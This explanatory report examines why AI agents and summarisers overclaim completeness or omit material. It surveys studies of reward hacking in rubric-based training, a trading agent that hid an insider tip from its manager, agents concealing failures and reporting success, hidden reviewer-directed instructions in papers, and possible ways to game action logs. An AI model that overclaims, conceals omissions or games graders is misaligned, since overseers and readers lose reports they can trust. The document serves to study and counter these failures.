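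In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about models trained on the judgments of people who see only part of what the model did. If people judge the model by what they believe happened, training can produce two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the model makes people overestimate its work more often. For example, an agent installing software might hide error messages so that a failed installation looks successful. The other is overjustification, in which the model does worse work because it spends effort on impressing people. Under the paper's assumptions, a model that is optimal for this kind of feedback will show at least one of these faults, unless it is also optimal for the real task.

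Both faults could appear in the board's summary. The agent would be inflating its work if it wrote "I have covered all relevant items" after skipping 90 reports. It might overjustify by spending three pages on how carefully it searched and one page on the incidents. If the board rewards detailed accounts of coverage, it could discourage inflation but encourage overjustification.

There is suggestive evidence that this incentive is why deployed agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and others that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. They also cite Greenblatt's description of agents that pursue "apparent success" and oversell incomplete work. The evaluator METR saw more cheating on its hardest tasks, as one would expect if false claims bring the greatest advantage when honest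 work is difficult. But agents may also overclaim because they learned from human writing, in which reports often end with an assurance, or because they failed to detect what they missed. Separating these causes would require training the same model with and without the incentive.

### Rewarding self-praise on purpose

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a controlled version of that comparison. Their system, CHERRL, scores each answer with two judges. One applies the rubric as usual, and the other looks only for a chosen feature, such as the model praising its own answer. The reward is:

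reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Because the researchers chose the bias and recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on health questions and separately on following instructions, then tested it on benchmarks:

| | Health benchmark | Instruction-following benchmark |
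|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Trained with no bonus | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Training with the bonus left the model worse than it had been before any training, even as the reward kept rising. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was going well.

In the instruction-following run, the model began to exploit the bonus only at about step 478, so a check of the first few hundred steps would have found nothing wrong. By comparison, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116. Early in training, answers with self-praise were less likely than others to do the task well, so the rubric score worked against them. When asked, the model produced self-praise in 95% of trials, and the exploitation spread quickly once it began.

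The researchers built this bias into the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary judges have it. *OPD Before RL* provides evidence that they do, because nobody had told its judge to reward claims of compliance. A completeness statement such as "this covers every item" also differs a little from self-praise such as "this is an excellent answer," because it makes a claim about coverage, which is what a rubric on completeness assesses.

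### When training rewards coverage itself

Rewarding real coverage also has drawbacks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, then had three frontier models judge the results. The judges preferred one trained medical model to its untrained version on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they were not.

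On seven-point scales, training had changed the judges' ratings of that model as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained models wrote longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults. People can list what an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational and did not test whether changing the weights would remove the effect.

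These models answered questions rather than summarising documents, but the same pressure could affect the board's agent. An agent rewarded only for the number of relevant incidents it mentions would score well by mentioning all 400. Its completeness statement would then be true, but the board would still have to find the important reports itself.

The study also examined points that the training judges awarded and all three frontier judges rejected. In about 35% of these 53,447 cases, the training judge treated something absent or unstated as if it were present, sometimes by inferring a claim that the answer had never made. AI judges that often miss omissions in clinical notes would also be poor at penalising omissions in training.

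### Making false claims harder to get away with

Most proposed remedies raise *d*, the chance that the grader catches a false claim. The most direct is to use a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of a model's newly "satisfied" criteria that all three frontier judges rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge costs substantially more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

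A judge can also be required to quote the text that earns each point. In *OPD Before RL*, regrading under the new instructions cut the fine-tuned model's average from 0.830 to 0.422, and a further check of the quotations lowered it only slightly more, to 0.404. The researchers used this method to measure the problem and did not train a model against it, so a model might still learn to produce text that looks good when quoted. The method is also better for checking that a derivation is present than for checking that a summary is complete, because no quotation can show that nothing is missing.

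Another remedy is to vary the scoring criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that a model could not count on the same shortcut every time. Without dropout, the score from the training judge kept rising on a set of medical questions, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with about half of the criteria dropped. Even with dropout, the score ended 16.4 points below its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it. Dropout may help less against a general claim such as "this answer meets the criteria", which could earn credit on whichever criteria remain.

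Giving the grader the action record would help most with process claims. If the record shows that the agent opened 310 reports, the grader can reject "I read all 400" every time, and *d* is close to 1. The record has to come from software that the agent can't alter, since training would otherwise reward agents for altering it. Agents will probably also learn to satisfy whatever the record measures. If printing one line counts as opening a file, an agent could print one line from each of the 400 files and truthfully report that it had opened them all. Measuring how much text reached the agent would make this shortcut less useful.

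### Rewarding admissions

A developer can also raise *a*, the reward for admitting a failure. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did this by including partly or wholly impossible tasks in GPT-5's training and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete them. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done. When researchers removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers about 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample of conversations resembling ordinary use, the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5.

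The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after this remedy, and 205 of their 219 incomplete reviews (93.6%) were still misleading. OpenAI also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work, according to Smyth and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the remedy failed, because nobody ran the same models without it, and they might have done even worse. The tasks also differ. A missing image makes a question impossible to answer, and the model has to notice only one thing. Reading 221 files is possible but tedious, and an agent that skips 85 of them can still produce a plausible report. Training a model to admit that it can't do a task may therefore not teach it to admit that it skipped part of one it could have finished.

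In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, instead had a model finish its main answer and then write a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the main answer. A model that cut corners to earn a high score could therefore admit this without losing the score.

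In the simple model of rewards, an agent can earn the reward for an ordinary admission or the reward for a false claim, but not both. A confession removes the need to choose. OpenAI tested confessions on a version of GPT-5 with tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, it hid a larger share of its actual misbehaviour.

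Confessions have two limits as evidence that a summary is complete. The judge has to recognise an honest confession, which is difficult if it can't tell what the model left out. The model also has to recognise the omission, so it wouldn't confess to leaving out a near miss it mistook for routine.

### Leaving things out while every sentence stays true

Readers take the facts in a summary as representative, so anyone who controls the selection can change what readers conclude without writing a false sentence. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) also notes that a summary of a public event can preserve every quotation and still add a connection between facts that changes whom readers blame. It suggests marking which parts of a summary the sources report directly and which depend on interpretation. These marks would help readers question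 a conclusion, but they wouldn't reveal a missing fact.

Selection can have large effects even if nobody intends them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people said they would buy a product about 84% of the time after reading AI summaries of positive reviews, and about 52% of the time after reading the original reviews. The summaries also changed the tone of their sources, relied too much on text near the beginning and contained invented material, so omission explains only part of the difference. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of online discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced. Someone who wanted either effect could get it from an ordinary summariser without asking it to lie.

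Three parties could make an omission deliberate: the model, the operator who deploys it, and whoever wrote part of the source.

Tests have shown models hiding things from the people they report to. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure and gave it an insider tip. It often traded on the tip, then left the tip out of its report to its manager and gave other reasons for the trade. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Guo and others, who gave agents broken tools, missing files or decoy sources and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success. Tang and others examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes. These cases involve models concealing facts about their own work. A model that leaves out four of 400 incident reports because they would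 embarrass its developer is a hypothetical extension of them.

An operator can instruct a model to disregard part of the evidence, and users normally can't see those instructions. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had been instructed to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company confirmed this, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Each sentence that Grok drew from the remaining sources could still have been accurate. A hospital supplier could hypothetically use the same method by having its summariser play down complaints about its own equipment.

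A language model reads instructions and documents as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that someone has placed in a document. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding concealed messages to AI reviewers in 17 research papers. Some asked for only a positive review or told the reviewer not to mention negatives. This shows that authors have tried to influence what an AI system leaves out, but not how often they succeeded. Someone responsible for an accident might hide a similar instruction in an incident report.

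In all these cases the summary may include the statement "I have covered all relevant items", and the statement may even be sincere. A model that has accepted an instruction to ignore certain sources no longer counts them as relevant.

The board may find it hard to tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one, because a single missing report looks the same either way. Several missing reports can form a pattern. Suppose that 40 reports are relevant, that ten of these concern one contractor, and that the summary omits four, all about that contractor. If the omissions were random, the probability of this would be:

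C(10, 4) / C(40, 4) = 210 / 91,390 ≈ 0.2%

The board should then ask why, but it shouldn't assume a motive. For example, the contractor may submit its reports as scanned images that the agent can't read.

A random sample drawn after the summary arrives is as good at detecting deliberate omissions as accidental ones. Checks that rely on the agent's reasons for excluding reports are weaker, because whoever caused the omission may also have shaped those reasons.

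### Readers who stop checking

A completeness statement should reduce a reader's checking only as much as it reduces the chance that something is missing. In OverclaimBench, a claim of full coverage lowered the probability that a review was incomplete from 68% to 53% at best. If the benefit of checking is proportional to that probability, the claim reduces the benefit by about a fifth. A reader who takes the claim at face value sees no benefit in checking, so a false claim can exploit that reader by discouraging checking more than the evidence justifies.

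Auditing standards remove the opportunity to exploit a statement of completeness, because a signed letter from management does not reduce the audit work required. A board would get the same protection if it decided how many reports to sample before seeing the summary.

The available experiments don't directly test whether readers check less when told that a summary is complete, but they do test related questions. *First Impressions* cites research showing that people who see an AI summary among their search results are less likely to click on the links below it. Many of them may have found what they needed, but someone who doesn't open the links can't discover what the summary left out.

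In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. If expressions of doubt make people more careful, assurances may make them less careful, but that is an inference. Testing it directly would require giving readers identical summaries with and without a completeness statement and counting how many open the source.

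Readers who don't check can also make the training problem worse. If developers train a model on readers' ratings, a reader who approves an incomplete summary because it claims to be complete rewards the claim, much as the judge in *OPD Before RL* did.

### A summary can change what a witness remembers

Even readers who know the source at first hand, such as a doctor who was at the consultation or a police officer who was at the scene, may miss an omission, because a summary can alter the memory they would check it against.

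Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The clips differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise both clips five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a neutral, factual account of at least 300 words and, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, told the models to include everything essential.

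Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the 19 details that the researchers considered central, with almost no difference between the two models. A lack of space doesn't explain this, because the summaries averaged about 305 words for 25 seconds of film. The sample was small, though, with two similar clips and one prompt, and describing video may be harder for the models than summarising text.

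In a second experiment, which tested memory, participants watched one of the clips and read a 21-sentence summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. Half read an accurate version, and half read one in which the researchers had changed the sign. Everyone then had to choose, from their own memory of the clip, whether it had shown a stop sign or a yield sign. Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those who read the accurate summary were right, compared with 44.8% of those who read the altered one. Guessing would have produced about 50%. Participants still remembered other things well, and 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or night.

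The accurate summary may account for some of the 39-point difference by helping people who had forgotten the sign. That can't explain why the misled group did worse than chance, which suggests that some people had adopted the summary's version. Knowing that the text came from an AI system did not protect them. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that 46.3% of the misled readers answered correctly when told that software had written the summary, and 43.4% when told that a human professional had, a difference that was not statistically significant.

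The experiment changed a detail rather than removing one, so it doesn't show that people forget a collision because a summary leaves it out. It also didn't test a completeness statement. But it does weaken a common argument for AI-drafted records, that a person who was there will catch the mistakes. Witnesses would notice an absurd error, such as the police report that said an officer had turned into a frog because the AI system had picked up a cartoon's soundtrack. They are less likely to notice a plausible error after reading a fluent account that contains it.

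People who know the source could protect themselves by writing down what they consider important before reading the summary. A doctor could note three or four key points at the end of a consultation and look for each one in the AI system's draft. The notes would take a minute or two, and the draft could not influence them.
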